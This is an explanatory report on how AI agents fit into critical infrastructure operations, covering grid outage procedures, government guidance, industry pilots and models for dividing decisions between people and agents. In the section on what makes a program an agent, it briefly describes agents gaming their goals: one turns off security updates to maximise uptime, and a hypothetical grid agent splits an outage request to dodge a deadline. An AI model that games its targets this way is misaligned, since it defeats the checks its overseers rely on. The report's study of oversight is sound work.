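# Integrating AI agents into the operations and organisation of critical infrastructure

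## How infrastructure is run and what an AI agent adds

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that supply services a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, telecommunications and hospital care. Governments define the term differently. US federal law reserves it for systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. An infrastructure operator is the organisation that runs such a system, for instance a grid company or a water utility. Some operators have begun to give part of their work to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over several steps and can act on other systems. An agent has to fit into the way this work is already organised, with fixed roles and steps that need someone's consent.

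### The control room

Most infrastructure operators run their systems from a control room staffed day and night. Duty operators monitor the equipment on screens, respond to alarms, and send commands, either directly to a device or by telephone to someone beside it. A shift supervisor runs the room and makes decisions that duty operators may not make alone. Planners work from a day to a year or more ahead and fit maintenance around expected demand. Maintenance crews do the physical work.

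Written procedures set out who does what, in normal running and in emergencies. Under change management, staff propose, assess, approve and record a change to equipment, settings or software before anyone makes it. The shift log is a running record of events and decisions that the next shift relies on to know the state of the system. PJM, which coordinates the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C., sets out such duties in detail in *Manual 03* (2026). If a protective relay, the device that detects a fault and trips a line, fails in a way that changes how faults clear, PJM's duty operators, called dispatchers, must tell the affected neighbours, correct their computer model of the grid and log the correction.

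### Operational technology and the Purdue model

The screens and relays belong to operational technology (OT). The US standards institute NIST defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the same definition. Nine government agencies endorsed this guide, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australian and other partners. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and personnel records. A fault in IT usually means lost data or time, whereas a fault in OT can open a valve or black out a district. OT equipment tends to be old, and it often has timing requirements that an AI system may not meet.

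Engineers commonly sort the two with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What sits there | Example | Uses of AI in CISA's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A pressure sensor | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A programmable logic controller that runs one pump | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing |
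| 2 | Supervision of one process | The display on which a duty operator watches that process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | A historian, the database of past measurements | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to duty operators |
| 4 | Business network of the site | The system that issues maintenance work orders | Language models and agents for business processes, joint analysis of OT and IT data |
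| 5 | Corporate network | Company email and finance | As level 4 (the guide treats the two together) |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chat assistants, typically work at levels 4 and 5, in some cases on data exported from the OT network. This describes usual practice at the end of 2025, not a rule. The agencies do warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

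The levels matter for agents because a single job can cross them. Taking a power line out of service, for example, involves a request, which is an office document, and a command to open the line's circuit breaker, which passes through levels 2, 1 and 0.

### A planned line outage without AI

Suppose a company that owns transmission lines in PJM's area wants to repair a circuit breaker. The company has the right and the duty to maintain its equipment, but PJM must approve the outage first.

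A planner at the transmission owner files a request in PJM's outage system, giving the date, the equipment, the planned switching times, a description of the job and how quickly the equipment could return in an emergency. The request must also list every line that the work leaves connected at only one end. For an outage of more than five days, the request is due before the first of the month six months ahead; for a shorter one, it is due before the first of the preceding month. Outages of more than 30 days also have a deadline of 1 February before the planning year that starts in June, and the earlier deadline applies. PJM approves an on-time request unless the outage endangers reliability. It may refuse a late one merely because the outage would force it to run more expensive power stations.

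PJM's engineers then study whether the rest of the grid could carry the power with this line out, and whether it still could if something else failed. They study the request together with the other outages expected in the same period. For a long outage in July, they begin on 1 January and try to give the owner a result by the end of January. If two owners want conflicting outages and both filed on time, PJM gives priority to the earlier request. If the engineers find a problem, PJM looks for a better window and negotiates with the owners of lines and power stations. At least six weeks ahead, the line's owner must separately warn any power station that the outage would disconnect. PJM gives its decision by 14:00 two days before the outage starts.

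On the day of the outage, the owner's dispatcher works from switching instructions, a written sequence of the devices to open and close. The circuit breaker opens first because it can interrupt a heavy current, which an ordinary disconnector generally cannot. Half an hour before the expected switching time, the owner's dispatcher asks PJM's dispatcher for final approval, and must report back if the switching is not complete within 30 minutes of getting approval. If PJM sees an overload after the line goes out, or sees that one further failure would cause a violation, it orders the line back into service.

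The crew's safety depends on a second chain of approvals, prescribed by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). One crew member becomes the employee in charge and asks the duty operator who controls the line to de-energise a particular section. Staff open every switch through which power could reach that section, disable the switches where the design allows, and tag them to show that people are at work. They also tag remotely controlled switches at the point of control and disable the remote function where the design allows. Disabling it would stop a software agent, as well as a careless colleague, from operating the switch remotely. The duty operator then gives the employee in charge a clearance, the American counterpart of a work permit. The crew must still test the line for voltage and connect it to earth before anyone may treat it as dead.

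The steps are reversed when the line returns to service. The employee in charge warns the crew, checks that everyone is clear and that the earth connections are off, reports this to the duty operator and releases the clearance. Nobody else may release it unless the employer has formally transferred the responsibility. Until every crew has released its clearance and the tags are off, no one may start to re-energise the line at that point, even if PJM has ordered it restored. The owner's dispatcher then asks PJM for approval again, which gives PJM time to adjust generation before the line comes back.

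This process involves months of desk work on text, calendars and calculations before the last hours, when people operate switches and work within reach of conductors. An infrastructure operator could give an agent much of the desk work without giving it any role in those last hours.

### What makes a program an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps. It can act by operating tools, meaning other programs or devices. Infrastructure operators have long used other kinds of automation, and the same outage shows how they differ.

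*Fixed automation* follows rules that an engineer wrote. For example, a relay trips the line whenever the current passes a set limit. Programs written in ladder logic, a common way of programming industrial controllers, are also fixed automation. A *predictive model* has learned from past data. It may estimate that a breaker has a high chance of failing within a month, and a person then decides what to do about it. A *chat assistant* answers questions in words. A planner might ask how much notice a nine-day outage needs, read the reply and carry on with the job.

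An agent might be told to arrange nine days of work on this line next spring. It could check the crews' calendar, run a network study, find a clash with a power station's own maintenance, choose another week, file the request and revise it if PJM objects. Nobody would have spelled out those steps beforehand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its partners, singles out this ability to work towards underspecified objectives, along with autonomous action and long-term planning. The agents it describes combine an LLM with tools, outside data, memory and a planning routine, and some can create further agents for parts of a task. CISA and its partners use a broader definition that includes systems combining other machine-learning techniques.

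The difference between an AI agent and a chat assistant depends on permissions, the technically enforced rights to read data or perform an action. A chat assistant becomes an agent when it is given the right to file and revise outage requests in pursuit of a goal, and it is close to being an adviser again if it loses that right.

An agent can deal with cases its designers did not list, but that freedom also makes it harder to test than a relay. LLM developers usually build in some randomness, so identical inputs can produce different outputs, and a model may invent a plausible fact that later steps rely on. An agent can also meet its goal in a way nobody wanted. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, a grid agent with a target for on-time requests could split one nine-day job into two short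 ones, each with a much later deadline, and so defeat the purpose of the six-month study. A human planner might do the same, but would probably have some idea of why PJM would object.

### Two forms of human oversight

People can supervise an agent in two basic ways. Approval before action, often called human-in-the-loop, requires a person's consent before the agent can proceed. Supervision with override, or human-on-the-loop, lets the agent act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For the outage request, the agent would prepare the form and a planner would submit it under the first arrangement. Under the second, the agent would submit and amend requests while the planner watched.

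Approval before action and supervision with override already exist between human organisations. The grid operator PJM gives final approval half an hour before switching, and its power to order a line back into service once trouble appears is close to supervision with override. PJM uses both because a study done weeks earlier cannot foresee everything that happens on the day.

Official language is looser than these definitions. CISA and its partners use "human in the loop" both for an engineer who puts a model's recommendation through ordinary change management and for a threshold that brings in a person while AI is changing control logic. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before duty operators notice it. Supervision with override gives little protection in that case. ASD's ACSC and its partners list mandatory approval, live monitoring with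 interruption, and audit and reversal afterwards as separate controls. They say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### The two joint government guides

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI in the United States issued the guide on AI in OT jointly with the national cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents, and sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

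CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to ask, before buying any AI system, whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025) likewise said when it announced the guide that AI belongs in OT only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Under the guide, operators that go ahead should test away from live equipment and send data out of the OT network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. They should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They should also ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off. The guide states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

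CISA (2026) announced the guide on agentic AI on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued it. The guide concentrates on LLM-based agents in IT environments and sorts their risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected agents, and accountability. It makes more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The central ones are to give each agent its own verifiable identity and only the permissions its task requires, extend its autonomy in stages, require human approval for high-impact actions, and make it stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

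Both documents are advisory, and binding duties come from other law. The agencies state that every action under the first is voluntary and that the second is general material, not legal advice. The OT guide defines agents and lists them in its Purdue table but contains little else about them, while the agentic guide refers readers back to the OT guide for governance in OT. An infrastructure operator that wants an agent to propose switching operations on a live grid therefore has to piece together its rules from both.

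The May guide also recommends a narrower use of agents than it reports. ASD's ACSC and its partners open by observing that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities, but on the same page they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their later recommendations on approving high-stakes actions suggest that they expect many organisations to go beyond this advice.

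Read strictly, the advice would rule out using an agent even for some paperwork. PJM can classify an outage as market-sensitive if it reveals when a power station will be off, and it generally does not publish such outages. An agent that only prepared outage requests would still handle that information.

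## Where AI agents work in infrastructure operations today

Most public accounts of AI agents in infrastructure come from the electricity industry, and most describe pilots or plans. The agents search documents, draft reports and run simulations. Some companies let machine-learning software control equipment directly, but the best-known examples contain no language model.

### Checking outage requests in California

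California ISO, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, began testing agents in 2025 on outage requests like those PJM handles. Hundreds of its employees process hundreds of outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written for California ISO about the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain that the data in each request feeds reliability studies and the electricity market. A wrong entry can therefore cause problems later in real-time operations.

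The tool under test is Genie, from the software supplier OATI. It reads new requests and their free-text notes, along with past outage records, operating procedures and public price data. It answers questions from relevant documents it retrieves, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so the reader can check the source. OATI has divided the work among several agents. One picks out keywords using California ISO's own dictionary of terms and flags apparent discrepancies. Another looks for similar past outages, and a third compiles nightly summaries for the departments involved. Staff can also ask questions in a chat window, such as which requests might limit a particular transmission path tomorrow.

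Genie cannot approve an outage. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe its suggestions as advisory and say that staff make the final decision. OATI calls the components agents, but these limits make Genie closer to an adviser. Publicity for the project has been less precise about its role. Smart Energy International (2025), in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, announced that AI had "breached the control room doors", and Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice president, told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage outages with AI.

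In July 2025, California ISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI aimed to have Genie inside the outage management application by December. California ISO first wanted to know whether Genie saves time, but it had not yet established how long a review takes without it. Time saved is also an incomplete measure. In Thakur's example, an agent picks the three most relevant procedures out of hundreds of documents. If a fourth procedure matters and nobody opens it, the review is worse even though it takes less time. Neither California ISO nor OATI appears to have published results since.

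OATI runs the models in its own data centres, which already hold California ISO's data, so information about market-sensitive outages does not go to an outside AI company. Someone still has to decide which outages each employee may see through the chat window.

### Advice for duty operators in an emergency

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that would quickly advise grid operators on duty. According to the science news site AZoM, it is meant to help them choose which lines to shut off during a wildfire, keep power flowing in a hurricane, and respond to a physical or cyber attack. PNNL wants to use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge, in this case of the physics of the grid. The hope is that it will make up fewer answers than an LLM alone.

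PNNL's work is still in development. Its researchers will run scenarios in the laboratory's own operations centre, which is a research facility, and they have announced no results. The AI is meant to sort information and help a person decide.

One of PNNL's reasons for the project fits poorly with an advisory role. Todd Hay, a PNNL engineer, argues that duty operators need automated tools because large data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. No person can read a recommendation that quickly. Advice could help a duty operator prepare for such swings or recover from them, but only equipment that acts without human approval can respond while they happen.

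### Agents that run grid studies

Grid studies like the one PJM does before an outage rely on simulation. Engineers at RTE, the French transmission grid operator, collect data, choose assumptions, run a simulator and look at the results, and often they change the assumptions and start again. RTE's ten-year network plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose having agents do much of this repetitive work, and they have built the first component.

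Their design depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The component they built, pypowsybl-mcp, is a server that sits between an agent and RTE's open-source simulator. A study would proceed as follows:

1. An engineer asks a question in ordinary words. One test request concerned a standard 118-node model of a grid and asked which limits the grid would violate if line 171 were disconnected.
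2. A planning agent, which knows the available tools and the skills of the other agents, breaks the question into steps. The engineer approves or corrects the plan.
3. An executor agent calls the tools in order. It loads the network model, defines the loss of the line and starts the analysis.
4. The simulator does the calculation. Meanwhile the server keeps the network model and interim results in memory, because most MCP servers treat each call as independent and would forget a change made one step earlier.
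5. The server shortens the output, which could otherwise exceed the amount of text an LLM can handle at once. It filters out limit violations that it classes as non-binding and groups other results. The agent can still request the details.
6. The agent writes a summary. The engineer checks it and gives consent before the study enters another round.

In this design, the LLM chooses the calculations and describes their results, but the simulator produces the numbers, which removes one source of invented figures. An agent could still select the wrong line, start from an unsuitable assumption or leave an important violation out of its summary. The filter in step 5 poses a similar risk, because an engineer who reads only the summary depends on a rule that someone wrote in advance about what to leave out. As a safeguard, one of the server's 34 tools exports a study as a separate program, which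 a colleague can inspect and run again without the LLM.

Sixteen of the tools inspect or modify only a model of the network, so if the agent opens a line there, the real line stays closed. Picault and Goubet also want the available tools to depend on the user's job, so that someone who operates the grid could not use the tools planners use to change the network's structure. They describe this as a requirement and an open design problem.

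In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step analysis on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid, whereas most earlier demonstrations used simplified cases. Picault and Goubet give no success rate and no comparison with engineers, so the tests show that an agent can finish such a study, but not how often it gets one right. They plan to evaluate the tools without any agent, then agents on predefined tasks, and finally the experience of RTE's staff.

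Southern California Edison, a large electricity distributor, has tried agents on requests to connect new customers. *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the system as announced by its vendor, ThinkLabs. The system learned to predict power flows by training on tens of thousands of simulated situations on part of Edison's network. Agents then report likely overloads and recommend remedies, such as installing a battery or arranging for a customer to use less power at certain times.

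According to the announcement, an engineer spends an average of six hours on the data, calculations and report for one project, but customers wait 30 to 35 days for the analysis because of the number of requests and the engineers' other duties. ThinkLabs, the vendor, says its system processes a year of hourly data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes and writes a report with recommendations in under 90 seconds. These figures cover only computing time. The system could shorten the wait considerably, provided that an engineer can check its report in much less than six hours.

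PJM and the utility Duke Energy also use AI in parts of the process for connecting new power stations, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. National Grid, which supplies electricity and gas in New York and Massachusetts, has agreed to use planning software from Air Space Intelligence (2026). The vendor's release describes future work, supported by a state grant for demonstration projects, although its headline uses the word "deploy". The software is meant to generate and compare millions of planning scenarios by itself and make recommendations to planners and duty operators.

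### US government projects

The US Department of Energy pays for much of the research through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The department selected nearly 300 projects in the first round in July 2026, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opens negotiations, and the department can withdraw before paying anything. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid projects aim to help manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support duty operators in real time. They include the Scalable Agentic Grid Engine of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

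Some prominent Genesis projects are building tools that agents might use, rather than agents themselves. GridFM, a three-year project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, will train a model on grid data such as voltages and power flows. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* reports a $14.2 million award and a target of one billion simulations a day. The partners include National Grid, Con Edison and New York's grid operator. Participating utilities supply operational data.

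Brookhaven already uses a model of this kind in GridSearch, which screens possible sites for data centres and other large consumers. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the work, claims that it has made simulations up to 1,000 times faster and cut some studies from months to minutes. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that the Department aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster. This lower target is plausible even if Hamann's figure is right, because a decision to connect a data centre also involves negotiation and review.

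In another Genesis partnership, Microsoft and the Department are working on AI to automate the control of nuclear reactors and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories, according to Larson (2026) in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*. This is a research programme and does not show that an agent runs a commercial power station.

### Autonomy levels in telecoms

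Telecoms companies change many network settings through software, so an agent could make these changes as well as recommend them, without anyone operating equipment by hand. TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all circumstances. At level 1, software helps with routine tasks. At level 2, it runs some tasks automatically under set conditions, and at level 3 it detects changes and adjusts part of the network. At level 4, it also analyses and decides across several parts of the network to meet goals that people set.

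The scale measures how much work people have handed over to software, not how well the software does it or what kind of software it is. A network can reach a fairly high level using fixed rules, so a company's claim to have reached level 3 or 4 is not evidence that it uses language-model agents. For language-model agents, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gaps in communication networks as in power systems, including a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and inadequate human oversight.

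### Learned controllers without a language model

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has used reinforcement learning to control a distillation column at a chemical plant. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the result and learns to choose the actions that score well. Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator before it took over valves that plant staff had adjusted by hand.

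DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a system that learned from past sensor readings how cooling settings affect energy use in Google's data centres. At first, staff applied the settings it recommended. Later, it applied them itself, within limits staff had set. The local control system checked each instruction against those limits, and staff could take back control at any time.

Both are cases of closed-loop control, in which a program measures the state of a process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for a person. They show that learned software can do this on working equipment, at least in favourable conditions. The sensors and possible actions were known in advance, and engineers could express success as a number. A room full of servers also warms up gradually, which leaves time to return to ordinary control, whereas a fault on a power line leaves no such time. The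 companies themselves measured the benefits they announced.

These successes are weak evidence of how well language-model agents would work. A cooling controller picks values for a fixed set of controls, so engineers can check every instruction against a permitted range. A language-model agent chooses its own steps, and a series of individually permitted steps can still cause harm. Operators can copy the precautions used with DeepMind's system, such as independent limits and a way to return to ordinary control, but they cannot count on the same reliability.

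### What surveys say about adoption

Surveys suggest much wider use than the published cases do. The consultancy Deloitte found that 38% of the utilities it surveyed were piloting or deploying agentic AI, compared with 68% for generative AI (T&D World, *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments*). 451 Research, the technology research arm of S&P Global, surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and at oil and gas companies and found wide adoption of AI in general, with mixed results so far (S&P Global, 2026).

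Deloitte's 38% combines small trials with full deployment, and respondents may define "agent" differently. The figure therefore does not measure the share of control rooms that use agents.

Surveys show wide interest in AI among utilities. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of National Grid, surveyed 166 utility leaders in 2025, according to Utility Dive, and Enlit World reports that 96% of them viewed AI as a strategic focus. A company can hold that view without committing much to AI. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, by a manager at the engineering services firm Actalent, cites what appears to be the same survey and adds that 42% were still exploring AI or at an early stage. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, based on a 2025 survey of more than 300 senior executives in oil and gas, utilities and renewables, describes companies as still strengthening the foundations for reliable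 use at scale.

Older AI techniques are more widespread than agents. Every utility in Deloitte's survey was piloting or deploying traditional AI, which Deloitte counted separately from generative and agentic AI. In August 2025 NEETRAC (2026), a research centre for the electricity industry, interviewed two US utilities. One, a customer-owned cooperative, had used machine learning since 2018 and later made generative AI available across the company. The other, an investor-owned utility, had used machine learning for decades in forecasting and analysis.

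The analyst firm Verdantix concludes in *Market Insight: AI In Grid Operations* that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but remains limited in autonomous real-time control. The published cases show the same pattern. Regulators are acting before agents take on real-time control. New York has already audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

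### The steps agents do and the steps people keep

A planned line outage shows how far the use of agents extends in late 2026. The cases come from different organisations, and no single company uses agents for all the steps in the middle column. The last two rows describe the ordinary American procedure.

| Step | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Check a new request | Flag discrepancies and find similar outages (California ISO, pilot) | Validate the request |
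| Find the relevant procedure | Rank documents and passages (California ISO, pilot) | Read and apply the procedure |
| Study the effect on the grid | Plan and run simulations, summarise results (RTE, early tests) | Choose assumptions, approve the plan, check the results |
| Find a remedy for an overload | Recommend options (Southern California Edison, first phase, for new connections) | Choose the remedy |
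| Approve the outage | No published case | Decide, and answer to the other companies affected |
| Switch the line off and on | No published case | Give the instructions and operate the equipment |
| Protect the crew | No published case | Issue and release the clearance, test and earth the line |

People have kept the authority to commit the organisation and to change the state of the grid, whether or not that is the hardest part of the work. Agents are already attempting network studies, which demand more calculation and arguably more expertise than the final approval. An agent may also have selected, filtered and summarised the material that people base their decisions on, so it can influence what gets approved even if it has no permission to approve anything.

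## Dividing decisions between duty operators and agents

An agent may select what a decision-maker reads, so an infrastructure operator has to decide what the agent is allowed to do at every step of a job, including steps that look like only preparation. Research on automation offers a way to break a job into such steps. How much human review a step needs depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would cause and how much of that harm a reviewer would prevent.

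### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the planned line outage, gathering information means collecting the request, the line's limits and the other outages due that week. Engineers analyse this information by simulation. Someone then chooses whether to approve, refuse or move the outage. People act on that choice first by entering it in the outage system and, months later, by opening a circuit breaker.

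The degrees come from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to people. Approval before action corresponds to level 5, and supervision with override roughly to levels 6 and 7. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because at level 6 the action goes ahead even if the duty operator was on the telephone and had no chance to object.

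A single autonomy level would describe most real systems badly, because they automate some parts of a decision more than others. Genie, the tool that California ISO is testing on outage requests, automates much of the information gathering and some of the analysis, but staff still choose what to do and carry it out. An overall rating of "low autonomy" would not show how strongly Genie influences which procedures a reviewer opens.

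Parasuraman and colleagues first judge a proposed division by its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill decay. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. This order helps prevent designers from automating whatever the technology allows and leaving people the rest. It does not specify how much weight each criterion deserves. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

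Agents built on language models complicate the scheme because they go through the four stages many times within one job. Every tool use is an action, although most only read data or change a simulation. The division therefore has to extend to individual tools. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers equip such agents, treats autonomy as a setting that developers can adjust for each task and tool. An outage agent might query past requests and run simulations freely but need consent to submit anything.

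### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four ways to combine human oversight with AI in critical infrastructure and gives criteria for choosing each.

| Mode | The person's part | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation (human-out-of-the-loop) | No routine part; the system works within preset safety limits and has a fallback | People are too slow to act, and the design and its safeguards assure safety | Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds |
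| Supervision with override (human-on-the-loop) | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | The process is stable, but the AI might misread a physical anomaly | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
| Approval before action (human-in-the-loop) | Consents before the system proceeds | A mistake could do major physical, social or environmental harm | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, safety limits, rules and the thresholds for escalation | Exceptional uncertainty or strategic trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability | Commanding the response to a large infrastructure failure |

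Sharma and Pursiainen's other criteria include the complexity of the task, the mental load on staff and the law. The paper is a conceptual argument, mainly about robots and other AI with a physical body, and contains no data on how the modes perform. They call the modes ideal types and expect real systems to switch between them or run several at once.

If the reviewer does not respond, work stops under approval before action but continues unchecked under supervision with override. The better mode depends partly on which failure the system can tolerate. A stalled outage request is a nuisance, but a stalled response to an overload can be as harmful as a wrong one.

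Supervision also requires that a late intervention can still help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that consults a person after taking an irreversible step has only notified them.

Human-in-command only partly determines who may act. People set goals and limits under the other modes too, and an instruction such as "keep the hospitals supplied" does not specify whether an agent must ask before each switching operation. A crisis plan therefore also has to state, for each type of action, whether the agent needs approval first.

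*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), drawing on Natarajan and colleagues, argues that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that a person makes the decision and the AI supplies information or advice. Genie works this way. Its users have to form a view of each request, while someone who approves an agent's finished proposal can consent without forming one.

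### A case that fits two modes

Suppose a storm disconnects a power line, and its current shifts to a neighbouring line and overloads it. An agent could relieve the second line by opening a circuit breaker at a substation to reroute power. This reconfigures the network, so it requires prior approval under the table. But it may also prevent a cascade of failures, a task that Sharma and Pursiainen give as an example of full automation.

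The time available settles most of the conflict. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) uses the concept of a Last Time To Decide, the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose the second line can carry the overload for 15 minutes before heat expands it so much that equipment disconnects it, and switching takes 4 minutes. The Last Time To Decide is then minute 11. If the agent presents its proposal at minute 2, the duty operator has 9 minutes to check it, so it is feasible for the operator to approve the action before it is taken.

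If the storm instead makes the voltage collapse within seconds, operators have no time to read a proposal, so the response must run without approval, though it need not come from an AI agent. Grid companies already use relays and other fixed automation for such cases, and engineers can test these against known limits. CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs for safety decisions, and an LLM may also be too slow. The need for speed therefore supports full automation, but it is a poor reason to use an autonomous agent. Restoring supply after the cascade has stopped is a separate job, and there is usually enough time for approval.

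That leaves events that allow a minute or two, which is long enough for an agent to act but hardly long enough for a person to review the decision carefully. Planners could approve a list of switching operations before the storm, while they have time to think, and state the conditions under which the agent may use each. However, the list covers only situations that someone foresaw, and Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to be least reliable in unexpected ones, so the agent should not act alone outside the listed conditions.

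### When review before action pays

Beyond the time available, the choice between approval and supervision depends on costs. A simple rule compares what review prevents with what it costs. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a proposal is harmful
- *L*, the loss if a harmful proposal goes ahead
- *r*, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one proposal
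- *d*, the cost of the delay

Without review, the expected loss from a proposal is *p* × *L*. With review, the company pays *c* + *d* for every proposal and still suffers the harmful ones that the reviewer misses, so the expected total is *c* + *d* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. Review is cheaper when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *d*.

Versions of this rule appear in research on other subjects. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the simplest version, which assumes that review prevents the whole loss and that delay does no harm. Review is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss but not when it costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers who miss errors, and its condition is the rule above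 without *d*. The same algebra applies to infrastructure, but it needs estimates specific to infrastructure.

Suppose an agent proposes changes to outage schedules. In this invented example, one proposal in 200 is harmful (*p* = 0.5%), reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones, and each review costs $650 ($150 in staff time and $500 in delay). Each review prevents an expected loss of $6,000 if a harmful change would cost $2 million, but only $60 if it would cost $20,000. Review is worth its cost when a harmful change would cost more than about $217,000.

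For the $2 million change, review is worthwhile as long as reviewers catch at least 6.5% of harmful proposals, so even a mediocre reviewer is better than none. But if the agent improves until only one proposal in 2,000 is harmful, review prevents an average loss of just $600 per proposal, and the rule no longer calls for it, even though the change could still cost $2 million.

The rule compares review with no review and leaves out the option of not using the agent. In the original example, reviewers miss 40% of the harmful proposals, so the expected loss is $4,000 for each change that could cause a $2 million loss. Review and delay bring the total to $4,650. If an engineer working alone makes a harmful change once in 1,000 changes, the expected loss is $2,000. Even with review, the agent would then have to save more than $2,650 per change in other costs to be worth using.

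All five quantities vary. *L* should be the loss that remains after other safeguards have worked. According to Mussi and colleagues, a decision to reschedule trains cannot create a safety-critical situation because the signalling works independently of whoever makes the decision. A bad decision makes trains less punctual, so a railway can review fewer rescheduling decisions. In the outage example, PJM's study would probably expose an error in a request filed months earlier. But relying on later checks can be dangerous. If the line's owner reduces its review because PJM will study the request, and PJM trusts the data because the owner has reviewed it, both will underestimate *L* because each is counting on a safeguard that the other has weakened.

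An unreviewed error may also cause further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Reviewing some actions can then be worthwhile even if the expected harm from a single one is below the cost of review, whereas without this effect the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. In one illustration, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of the actions when that harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is four-fifths. The model is conceptual and its figures depend on the assumed strength of the effect, but it explains why an early step can deserve more review than its immediate consequences suggest. For example, a wrong line rating can introduce errors into every study that uses it.

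*Queue & AI* (2026) treats human attention as a shared queue, in which an extra minute on one task makes the others wait. Review therefore holds up more work when duty operators are busy, such as on a stormy night, when the possible losses are also higher. If staff can review only a fixed number of proposals, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that they should choose those with the largest expected benefit from review, provided the estimates are accurate. These may not be the proposals about which the AI is least confident. For example, a fairly confident proposal that affects a hospital's supply may deserve review before a request with a doubtful spelling.

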